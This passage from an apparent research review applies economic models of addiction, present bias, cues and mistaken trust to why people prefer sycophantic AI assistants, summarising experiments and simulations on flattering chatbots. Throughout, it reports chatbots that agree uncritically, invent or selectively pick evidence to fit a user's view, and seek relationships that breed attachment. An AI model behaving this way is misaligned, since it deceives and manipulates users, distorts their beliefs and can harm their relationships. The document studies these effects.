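The user could also avoid the cue, perhaps by waiting until the next morning to open the assistant. Suppose the inconvenience of waiting is equal to losing 0.3 units, and waiting cuts the chance of hot mode to 10 percent. For a user whose chance would otherwise be 20 percent, waiting saves only 0.16 units of immediate loss, so it isn't worthwhile. For a user whose chance would be 50 percent, it saves 0.64 units and is worthwhile. Including the later effects of a lapse changes neither decision. The users who take the most care to avoid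 the cue may therefore be the ones with the strongest habit.

### When a cue changes tastes

A cue could also change what a person enjoys. In Laibson's *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (2001), repeatedly pairing a cue with a good makes the good more valuable when the cue is present. People in this model respond rationally to their changing tastes, so consuming the good when the cue is present is not a mistake, though they may still go to some trouble to avoid cues.

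Suppose a quarrel makes a frank answer hurt by 3 units today, while the agreeable answer is as pleasant as before. The agreeable answer's advantage today rises from 6 units to 9, and its net value compared with the frank one becomes 9 − 7.6 = +1.4. The user rightly picks it. They would rather not have had the quarrel, because their total is now −1.6 instead of the 0 they would have had with a frank answer on a calm day. But without the agreeable answer after the quarrel, their total would be −3.

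A hot-mode user makes the same choice after the quarrel and also ends up at −1.6. Removing the agreeable answer would raise this user's total to 0, because frankness hurts them no more than usual and they have only failed to consider next week. The first user would not benefit from losing the option.

Both theories can explain why people avoid cues, and both allow for people restricting their own choices, but they differ on why people do so. Bernheim and Rangel object that in theories like Laibson's, removing a temptation helps only if it also removes the craving, whereas many addicts enter rehabilitation because they expect cravings and want to be unable to act on them. They accept that a cue could change tastes and trigger a mistake at the same time, but they leave the change in tastes out of their model to study the mistakes separately.

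*Beliefs from Cues* (Conlon and Kwon, 2026) proposes that irrelevant cues affect people's beliefs by changing what comes to mind. A user who has just quarreled with a colleague may remember every other time the colleague was rude, and so believe an angry email is justified. The user's tastes haven't changed, and they may think carefully about the consequences, but they are relying on a biased sample of memories. An agreeable assistant would add to the bias if it repeated only the evidence the user had recalled.

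### What the cue might be

A quarrel or a spell of distress seems the most likely trigger for seeking affirmation. The experiments in which people discussed their own conflicts can't confirm this, because they didn't compare upset users with calm ones. Distress can also be a good reason to want comfort, so a rise in demand for agreement after a quarrel would fit Laibson's theory as well.

Notifications are easier to study because companies control when to send them. *Ads as Cues*, by Shleifer, Bordalo and colleagues, models an advertisement as a reminder of the pleasure a product gave people. In the model, advertisements work better on habitual consumers. If notifications from an AI assistant work similarly, they should bring back regular users more than occasional ones. That would show that notifications affect how often people open the assistant, but not whether they affect what kind of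 answer people want.

The assistant's own praise could also be a cue. A small taste of a drug makes a recovering addict much more likely to relapse, an effect called priming. Similarly, an assistant that begins with a compliment might lead a user who came for criticism to ask for reassurance instead. Such a cue would be hard to avoid because the user can't know it is coming until they have read it.

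A drug user in hot mode looks for the drug, but in all of these cases a distressed AI user may only be looking for someone to talk to. Since ordinary assistants already tend to take the user's side, this user would get an agreeable answer without choosing one. We would need evidence that cues affect the choice between agreeable and frank answers before applying the theory to that choice.

It is also unclear whether agreeable answers are strong enough to produce a hot mode. If the chance of entering it is zero, Bernheim and Rangel's model becomes an ordinary model of rational choice. They say that assuming a zero chance may be reasonable for goods that affect the brain systems behind craving less strongly than drugs do. They attribute the power of drugs to these systems having evolved without exposure to such potent substances. People have always been exposed to flattery, by contrast, though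 perhaps not at any hour they wanted it.

The philosopher Pickard argues that even craving for drugs is not irresistible. If so, a cue makes a choice more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the user in the email example gave in only 70 percent of the time in hot mode, they would pick the agreeable answer in 14 percent of weeks at first and 35 percent later, and the rest of the reasoning would still hold. Pickard also distinguishes cravings induced by cues from those based on a goal or an attachment. A user who misses a particular chatbot may have a craving based on attachment, which can arise without a quarrel or notification.

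### How cues differ from present bias

A user with present bias can prefer an agreeable answer without any cue, and gives the later harm some weight, but too little. A user in a cue-triggered hot mode ignores that harm. We can therefore tell the theories apart by varying both the cue and the harm.

The table compares three users, each with a weekly discount factor of 0.95. The present-biased user has a β of 0.7. For the user whose tastes change, a quarrel raises the immediate advantage of the agreeable answer from 6 to 9 units. For the third user, a quarrel always triggers hot mode.

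| User | Calm day, later harm of 8 | After a quarrel, later harm of 8 | After a quarrel, later harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Agreeable | Agreeable | Frank |
| Cue changes tastes | Frank | Agreeable | Frank |
| Cue triggers hot mode | Frank | Agreeable | Agreeable |

Real users would not behave so neatly, since a moderate cue might make someone discount the future more steeply without making them ignore it. Pennesi (2020), in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, develops a model in which cues can cause present bias. A user who asks for frankness on Sunday and flattery on Thursday might therefore be reacting to a cue they encountered on Thursday.

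Researchers could test this by asking a random half of users to describe a recent quarrel before they choose between a frank and an agreeable answer to an unrelated question. If describing the quarrel made no difference, such cues would be an unlikely explanation. If it made users more likely to choose the agreeable answer even when a mistake would have serious consequences, that would favor the hot-mode explanation.

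### Wanting and liking

The idea of a hot mode draws on research into why addicts keep taking drugs they no longer enjoy much. In 1993, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the drive to seek something, which they call "wanting", depends on different brain processes from the pleasure it gives, or "liking". According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), a dopamine system produces wanting but not liking. Drugs can make this system more sensitive for a long time in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more without liking it more.

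In experiments in the 1950s, rats learned to press a lever that electrically stimulated the brain's dopamine system. They pressed it 5,000 to 10,000 times in an hour and ignored food and water. Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation researchers had accepted for decades, that dopamine produces pleasure. Rats still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes after a toxin had damaged their ability to transmit dopamine. Dopamine also surges in anticipation of a reward, not while the animal is consuming it.

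The psychologists Berridge and Aldridge connect this to economics by distinguishing several kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and experienced utility is the enjoyment it brings. In their account, a cue-triggered craving raises decision utility. In the email example, a hot-mode user behaves as if the agreeable answer were worth more than the 7.6 units of discounted harm, but gets only 6 units of satisfaction from it.

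This suggests another way to separate Laibson's theory from Bernheim and Rangel's. In both, a cue makes people choose a good more often, but it increases what they gain from having it only in Laibson's.

Wanting is harder to measure than liking because wanting, in this sense, need not be conscious, so people may be unable to report it. The review *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* describes it as a state that can occur without pleasure or a goal. Wanting also varies from moment to moment. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, the strength of an urge depends on both the rewards a person associates with the cue and the current state of their dopamine system. The same notification could affect a user strongly one evening and not at all the next.

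### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

The best evidence on wanting and liking in AI use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its user. Relationship-seeking models joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. Relationship-avoiding models were cold and formal.

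The researchers produced these differences with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They added or subtracted different amounts to make five versions of the same model, from very cold to very warm. In simulated conversations, requests to change style had little effect on steered models but a large effect on models given only written instructions.

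The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the UK, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each person talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half government policy. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI after every conversation and answered questions about their attachment to it once a week.

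| Measure | Average difference, relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change in the difference |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking models |

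Participants who had talked to relationship-seeking models also said they were 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a divergence between liking and wanting. The relationship-seeking AI became less appealing, while signs of attachment to it grew.

The fall in appeal was modest, however. Relationship-seeking models became less engaging by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the whole study, while relationship-avoiding models became more engaging by 0.19 points per conversation. Slightly more than half of the narrowing from 11 points to 4 therefore came from the rising appeal of relationship-avoiding models, which makes it weaker evidence that people tired of the relationship-seeking ones. The narrowing still matters to companies that choose models by users' first reactions, because those reactions overstate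 how much people will go on preferring warmth.

Sadness at parting rose in all groups, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. The additional rise with relationship-seeking models was small and only just statistically significant. The last-week rise may reflect attachment, but participants might also have been sorry to finish the study, which over 93 percent agreed they had enjoyed.

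The researchers also used a measure that didn't rely on self-reports. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent said goodbye. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and goodbyes were not significantly more common with relationship-seeking models on average.

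Kirk and colleagues point out that novelty also fades in healthy relationships while attachment deepens. They think this case differs because participants felt less understood over time and a month with a relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. In the three-week study described earlier, by contrast, participants felt more understood over time. The two studies used different assistants and tasks, so it is unclear which result would apply to everyday use.

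### Who wanted the AI more while liking it less

The averages could hide large differences between participants, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting. Both rose for 45.2 percent of participants and both fell for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23.0 percent came to want it more but like it less, which they treat as a sign that dependency may be forming.

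For every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an estimated one more will show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25 percent of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking models and 21 percent with relationship-avoiding ones. So most people who showed it would probably have done so with a relationship-avoiding model too. The effect was larger when people also discussed emotional matters, with one additional case for every 11 people compared with discussing policy with a relationship-avoiding AI.

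The classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down. Someone whose liking fell by 1 point counts the same as someone whose liking fell by 30. Since the average changes in liking were small, many people must have been close to the dividing line. We therefore shouldn't read the 23 percent as the share of people who became addicted, and Kirk and colleagues don't claim it is.

### From relationship-seeking to agreement

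An AI can be warm or seek a relationship with a user without agreeing with them. But this model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 percent at the coldest setting tested to 88.6 percent at the warmest, though the experiment used a narrower range of settings. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to agreement, but we can't tell from the experiment how much. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for a proposal whatever the participant thought of it, so many participants must have heard a good deal of disagreement.

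The measure of wanting has limits too. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", but people can be sad that something has ended without feeling any urge to start it again, or feel an urge that they don't recognize as sadness. The study also paid people to talk to the AI at set times, so it could not show whether those who wanted it more would have used it more.

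The researchers also did not vary any cue. They found that repeated use changed how people felt about an AI, but did not test whether a notification or a quarrel could make someone use it against their better judgment. The result is compatible with Bernheim and Rangel's theory, but it doesn't test what distinguishes that theory from the others.

A gap between wanting and liking is also compatible with rational addiction. A participant who found the AI less engaging in the fourth week but was sadder to lose it could be showing what Becker and Murphy call tolerance and reinforcement. To decide whether continuing would be a mistake, we would need to know whether another conversation would leave this person better off than stopping, and we can't infer that from their ratings or their sadness.

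## Mistaken trust and the pleasure of being affirmed

A first-time user of an AI assistant has not formed a habit of hearing its praise or learned from past use to respond to cues. They may still prefer an agreeable answer, either because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy or because they enjoy being affirmed and accept some bad advice in exchange.

### Agreement as a sign of quality

People often can't check a source directly, so they judge it partly by whether its reports sound right. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* that a perfectly rational consumer would do this too. In their model, news outlets slant their reports toward what customers already believe in order to build a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off.

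The argument relies on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose a user is 80 percent sure that a colleague treated them unfairly, and asks an assistant that is right with probability *a*. The assistant will agree if it and the user are both right or both wrong:

P(agrees) = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*

A more accurate assistant is therefore more likely to agree with this user. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time). A good one would agree with probability 0.74 and a useless one with probability 0.50. If the assistant agrees, then

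P(good | agrees) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.60

If the assistant disagrees, the user's estimate of the probability that it is good falls to 0.34. Without having checked anything, the user now expects the assistant to be right 74 percent of the time if it agreed and 64 percent if it disagreed.

The gap grows with repetition. If an assistant agrees with a user on five unrelated questions, and the user was 80 percent confident in each view, the user becomes 88 percent sure the assistant is good. But a good assistant would probably disagree at least once in five questions, and four agreements and one disagreement leave the user only 71 percent sure. A user can therefore come to trust an assistant that always agrees more than one that is usually right.

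This user wants accurate advice and picks the assistant that seems to offer it, not out of habit or a lapse of will. Their mistake is to consider only good and useless assistants, and not flatterers that agree with everything. If they had considered all three equally likely at the start, five agreements would have lowered the probability that the assistant was good from 33 to 18 percent and raised the probability that it was a flatterer from 33 to 80 percent. A single disagreement would have shown that it wasn't a flatterer.

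Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers get independent evidence about the truth. In the example with two kinds of assistant, discovering one wrong answer offsets the trust gained from about four agreements. Mistaken trust should therefore be weaker for tax questions, where users discover errors, than for quarrels, where they seldom do.

Some experiments fit this account. In Naveed and Fain's study, people trusted the objective assistant less, and it was also more likely than the ordinary one to reduce their confidence in their opinions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary assistant made people more certain of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but seemed to reduce errors less. But participants rated it slightly less useful, so the added certainty didn't make them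 value it more.

Users can also fail to notice the flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They noticed that the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas, but tended to attribute such differences to their own prompts or to the task. One participant thought the more sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked it open-ended questions.

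### Simulated users who reason correctly

Mistaken trust can do great harm even to someone who reasons well. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried to explain why some people become highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), they simulated a user who starts out undecided on a question, such as whether vaccines are safe.

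In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial, then updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

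Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was sycophantic in every round. That chatbot's replies did not depend on the truth, and the user's first opinion largely decided the outcome. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less damage than one that invented it to please the user.

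When Chandra and colleagues allowed the chatbot to report only true evidence, fewer users spiraled, but sycophancy still raised the rate. In their model, the chatbot chooses between two pieces of evidence each round, and a fully sycophantic one reports whichever supports the user's stated view. If the user states the false view, at least one piece supports it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the user states the true view, at least one supports it 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²). An undecided user states each view half the time and so hears evidence for the truth in 60 percent of rounds, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But a user who is 80 percent sure of the falsehood hears evidence for the truth in only about 46 percent of rounds. Once users are more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, the chatbot's true reports will, on average, make them more confident in it.

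Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. These users spiraled much less often, but sycophancy still significantly raised their rate of spiraling when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10 to 50 percent of rounds. Above that, users could tell what it was doing and stopped relying on it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot was harder to dismiss because some of its replies were informative.

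Combining the two protections did not solve the problem either. Informed users spiraled more often with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements than with one that could invent evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than fabrications.

The simulated user hears from only one source for 100 rounds, and real conversations can also moderate people's choices, as Conlon and Schwardmann found. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how often people spiral, but it does show that we can't infer poor reasoning or weak self-control when someone does. It doesn't model the choice between assistants, so we still need the earlier argument about reputation to explain why a user would prefer the sycophantic one.

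### A number puzzle with biased examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a similar mechanism and tested it on people. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis *h* from some initial evidence *d*₀ and tells a chatbot, which replies with an example *d*₁ that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes this for independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might state and the examples they would get in return,

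E[P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = P(*h* | *d*₀)

so users as a group get no closer to the truth. Meanwhile, a user who keeps receiving examples that fit the same hypothesis grows more confident in it, whether or not it is right.

Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. Many people guess something like "numbers that increase by 2", but the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be correct, and got a new sequence from a chatbot. All the scripted sequences followed the true rule.

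| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants found the rule about as rarely with the ordinary chatbot as with the version Batista and Griffiths told to confirm people's guesses. When they told the chatbot to praise participants but gave it no instructions about sequences, 11.8 percent found the rule. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from the choice of examples, with praise adding little. The ordinary chatbot's examples may not have been attempts to please, since it could have interpreted a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

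Participants learned most from the random sequences but also lost the most confidence. If people chose an assistant by how sure they felt afterward, they would reject the most informative one here. Batista and Griffiths did not ask which chatbot people preferred, but 16.1 percent of those who saw random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Some may have disliked being contradicted, while others may have been stuck.

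### Enjoying a favorable belief

The other explanation is that people can prefer an agreeable assistant without being mistaken about it, because they seem to value some beliefs for their own sake. Economists usually assume that beliefs matter only because they guide decisions. Köszegi, who wrote the smoking study with Gruber, uses the term "ego utility" for the satisfaction people get from thinking well of their own ability.

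A simple extension of this idea shows how it could affect demand for frankness. Suppose a user feels at ease as long as they think it at least 50 percent likely that they behaved well in a quarrel, and this ease is worth 4 units to them. They currently put the probability at 70 percent. A frank answer that settled the matter would have a 30 percent chance of ending their ease, an expected loss of 1.2 units. If they were in the wrong, knowing it would let them apologize and repair the friendship. That benefit also has a 30 percent chance, so they should ask for the frank answer only if the repair is worth more than 4 units.

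If the user thought it only 40 percent likely that they had behaved well, they would have no ease to lose. A frank answer would give them a 40 percent chance of gaining it, worth 1.6 units, so they would want frankness even if it had no practical use. Köszegi likewise found that people with ego utility update their beliefs correctly but tend to become overconfident, because they stop looking for information once their beliefs are favorable enough.

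An assistant that always agrees gives the first user no information, so they stay 70 percent confident in their belief and remain at ease. They can know that the assistant always agrees and still prefer it, because they would rather not find out whether they are right.

Favorable beliefs can also be useful. The economists Bénabou and Tirole argue that self-confidence helps people persist, especially those whose present bias would otherwise make them quit. Suppose finishing a novel takes 5 units of effort now and brings 12 units later if it succeeds. A writer with a β of 0.6 and no other discounting will continue only if they think the chance of success is above 69 percent (5 ÷ 7.2), though in advance they would have wanted to continue if it were above 42 percent (5 ÷ 12). If the real chance is 55 percent, an assistant that persuades the writer it is 70 percent helps them carry out their own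 plan. If the real chance is 30 percent, the same assurance leads them into a project with an expected loss of 1.4 units.

Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest over time, counting both the pleasure of optimism and the bad decisions it causes. A little optimism usually helps, because the pleasure rises in proportion to the bias while the damage is tiny at first. If a bias of size *b* brings 2*b* units of pleasure and 5*b*² units of damage, the best bias is 0.2, and anything above 0.4 does more harm than good. By this reasoning, a user might benefit from flattery only if it is slight.

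### When affirmation is ordinary demand

Buying affirmation is ordinary demand if the user roughly understands how the assistant behaves and would choose it anyway. A clear example is someone who asks for encouragement an hour before a job interview, when it is too late to prepare. Flattery can no longer distort a decision, and a company that supplies it is giving the user what they want.

Self-deception makes this harder to defend. In the email example, one user accepted the agreeable answer only because they underestimated the later harm. An agreeable assistant can cause this mistake, because telling the user that the email is justified also persuades them that sending it will do little harm. The user then judges the harm of flattery using beliefs that the flattery has changed, so we can't treat their choice as informed.

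The pleasure may also depend on not checking whether the praise is accurate. Some praise is pleasant even when we know it is exaggerated, but the writer in the example persists only if they believe what the assistant tells them. Bénabou and Tirole recognize this problem. The people in their model know they tend to forget bad news, so they partly discount their own confidence. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimists don't notice their bias, yet they are better off with it. An uninformed choice can therefore be harmless, but we can no longer tell from the choice alone whether it is.

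There is some evidence that AI can change beliefs of this kind. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic after brief conversations with agreeable models.

### Preference at first contact

If people prefer an agreeable assistant because they mistakenly trust it or because they enjoy being affirmed, the preference should appear from the start, whereas a habit or a learned response to cues takes time to form. The preference appeared within a single session in both Cheng and colleagues' experiments and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

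A preference this early is hard to attribute to a habit formed with that assistant. But many participants had probably used other AI assistants, and all of them had heard flattery from people, so they may already have had some habit when they started. Present bias, which doesn't require a habit, also predicts a preference from the first interaction.

### Telling users about the flattery

Researchers can separate mistaken trust from a taste for affirmation by telling users that the assistant flatters them. Users who chose it because they thought it was accurate should then want it less, while those who enjoy the affirmation itself should still want it.

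*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

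| Measure | Label about agreement | Label about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

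The figures are differences from the no-label condition, in standard deviations. Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. People given either of the two stronger labels felt no less understood, validated or cared for.

This pattern suggests that both explanations are partly right. The labels made people trust the chatbot a little less and a little less keen to return, as we would expect if some of its appeal came from mistaken trust. People still felt understood, as we would expect if they also enjoy being affirmed. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, affirmation raised willingness to return by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. If answers in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, the labels lowered willingness to return by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so a rough comparison suggests that perhaps half or more of the preference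 would remain. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a frank chatbot, so they could not measure how much the labels changed people's preference for an affirming chatbot over a frank one.

The finding that labels did not reduce the chatbot's influence is less certain than the paper's title implies. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set a rule that they would conclude a label had no meaningful benefit only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, the plausible improvements from the two stronger labels ranged up to 0.19 and 0.20, so they could not rule out a meaningful benefit. Only the label about harms clearly had no meaningful benefit by this standard, and only on people's intention to repair the relationship.

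Even so, any benefit was small, and people may not have applied the warning to themselves. Someone who is 80 percent sure they were right can easily conclude that the chatbot agreed for that reason, even after seeing the banner. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery influenced people who recognized it as insincere.

Warnings have worked better when an AI argues for a political position. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which general warnings reduced the AI's effect on attitudes and beliefs by about 46 percent. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent. So people do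 sometimes act on warnings. They may be more willing to discount an AI that challenges their views than one that flatters them, but these studies differ from the labeling experiment in too many ways to show this.

Some users notice the flattery, and their reactions differ. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions among ChatGPT users and found that some said they could no longer trust its evaluations, while others valued its validation as a kind of therapy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people who saw a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34, but seeing it as uncritically agreeable had almost no relation to trust. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice affected people about as much whether or not they named sycophancy as a downside of AI.

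A stronger test would show users the flattery instead of just warning them about it. Naveed and Fain used a benchmark that describes the same conflict from each side to see whether a model tells both people they are in the right. Researchers could show a random half of users a model's replies to both sides of their own quarrel, then let all users choose between an agreeable and a frank assistant. If seeing the replies removed most of the preference for the agreeable one, mistaken trust would be the most likely explanation.

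If the preference remained after the demonstration, it still might not be a harmless taste, because a habit or present bias would also survive. If it disappeared, some users might have lost a pleasure that depended on believing the praise. To distinguish these users from those who had simply misjudged the assistant, researchers could ask beforehand whether they wanted to see how it treats the other side. Someone who wants accurate advice would have good reason to look, while someone protecting a favorable belief might prefer not to.

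## Which account the evidence on AI use supports

The evidence on AI use counts most against rational addiction, because no study clearly shows that demand for agreement grows with use. Mistaken trust and the enjoyment of being affirmed, the two explanations that don't involve addiction, both have some support. Present bias and cue-triggered choice are harder to judge because researchers have hardly tested their main predictions on agreeable AI.

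The table lists what each account predicts. The last column shows whether researchers have tested the prediction on agreeable AI or only on other goods, which here include AI use in general. Each of the seven predictions has been tested on at least one good.

| Prediction | Rational addiction | Present bias | Cue-triggered choice | Mistaken trust | Enjoyment of affirmation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
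| Demand for agreement grows with use | Yes | Only if affirmation is also habit-forming | Yes, through more frequent lapses | Yes, until users discover errors | No | Tested on AI, indirectly |
| News of a future charge lowers use now | Yes | Only if affirmation is also habit-forming | Yes, in cold mode | No | No | Only on other goods |
| Users want to restrict their later choices | No | Yes, if they foresee the problem | Yes, if they foresee the problem | No | No | Only on other goods |
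| Users want frankness in advance but agreement on the spot | No | Yes | Yes, after a cue | No | No | Only on other goods |
| Cues raise demand | Only if they change tastes | No | Yes, even when the harm is large | No | Only if they make comfort more valuable | Only on other goods |
| Users regret their choices | Only after a gamble goes wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, once they discover the error | Only after a gamble goes wrong | Observed on AI |
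| Disclosing the flattery lowers demand | Little | Little | Little | A lot | Little, unless users need to believe the praise | Tested on AI |

### Growth of demand with use

The best evidence on growth comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week study that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. People in the AI groups had four conversations a week about personal matters they picked from a list of 16. The list was weighted toward situations where validation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The assistants had no memory of earlier conversations.

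Participants felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed with both assistants, but the rise was steeper with the sycophantic one than with the neutral one. None of their other ratings after each session rose. Mood and certainty, for example, stayed flat or fell slightly.

Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still preferred to ask people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks.

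That pattern looks more like a level effect than a growing habit. In a level effect, the sycophantic assistant is more appealing from the start, by an amount that stays about the same. A habit takes time to build. If each conversation adds one unit to the habit stock and a fifth of the stock fades each week, four conversations a week produce a stock of 4 after one week, 7.2 after two and 9.8 after three. If people's inclination to ask the AI rose in proportion to the stock, the difference between the groups would have more than doubled from the first week to the third.

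A habit could still produce a nearly flat pattern if it faded very fast. If four fifths of the stock faded each week, it would rise only from 4 to about 5 over the same period. But a habit like that would mostly disappear within a week of stopping, so hardly anyone would find it difficult to quit.

The rise in feeling understood is weaker evidence of habit than it may seem. The ratings measure how people judged the assistant, not how much they wanted to use it. Some of the rise may also reflect familiarity, since it occurred with the neutral assistant too. The study fixed how often people used the AI and paid a $10 bonus to those who finished all 12 sessions, so it couldn't show whether they would have chosen to come back more often.

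One result does suggest how a habit could develop. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about as much time with other people. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In Becker and Murphy's model, past consumption can lead to more by making the alternative less attractive, and the obvious alternative to an AI's advice is a friend's. But the difference in satisfaction was small, the researchers treated it as exploratory, and we can't tell from these averages whether it was still growing.

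Growth was faster in an experiment that measured how often people use AI rather than what kind of answer they want. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to complete two short tasks with or without AI. Everyone then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for the others.

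This is hard to explain as a sensible habit, because in another of their experiments AI made people about 10 seconds slower on easy tasks. Participants who had just used AI were more inclined to believe that it saved time. So using AI may have led people to use it more by strengthening a mistaken belief, without changing their tastes.

### After a temporary limit

If people use something out of habit, a temporary limit should reduce their use even after it ends, as a temporary bonus for using less did in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues. The closest test on AI is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which blocked 36 AI services in the browsers of 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

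Two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the one-day group. But 326 participants also shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. People may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. They may also have cut back on other assistants, which the ChatGPT records would not include. Recorded use varied so much between people that a modest lasting effect can't be ruled out.

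Even a clear drop in AI use would have been ambiguous. During the block, some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The two-week group also became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks later. Someone who discovers that they like asking a colleague may use AI less for that reason, even if their AI use was never a habit.

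These participants mostly wanted help with practical tasks, and only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a habit of being affirmed. To test for such a habit, researchers would have to withhold agreeable answers for a while, without changing anything else about the assistant, and then see what people chose. No published study appears to have done this.

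### News of a future price

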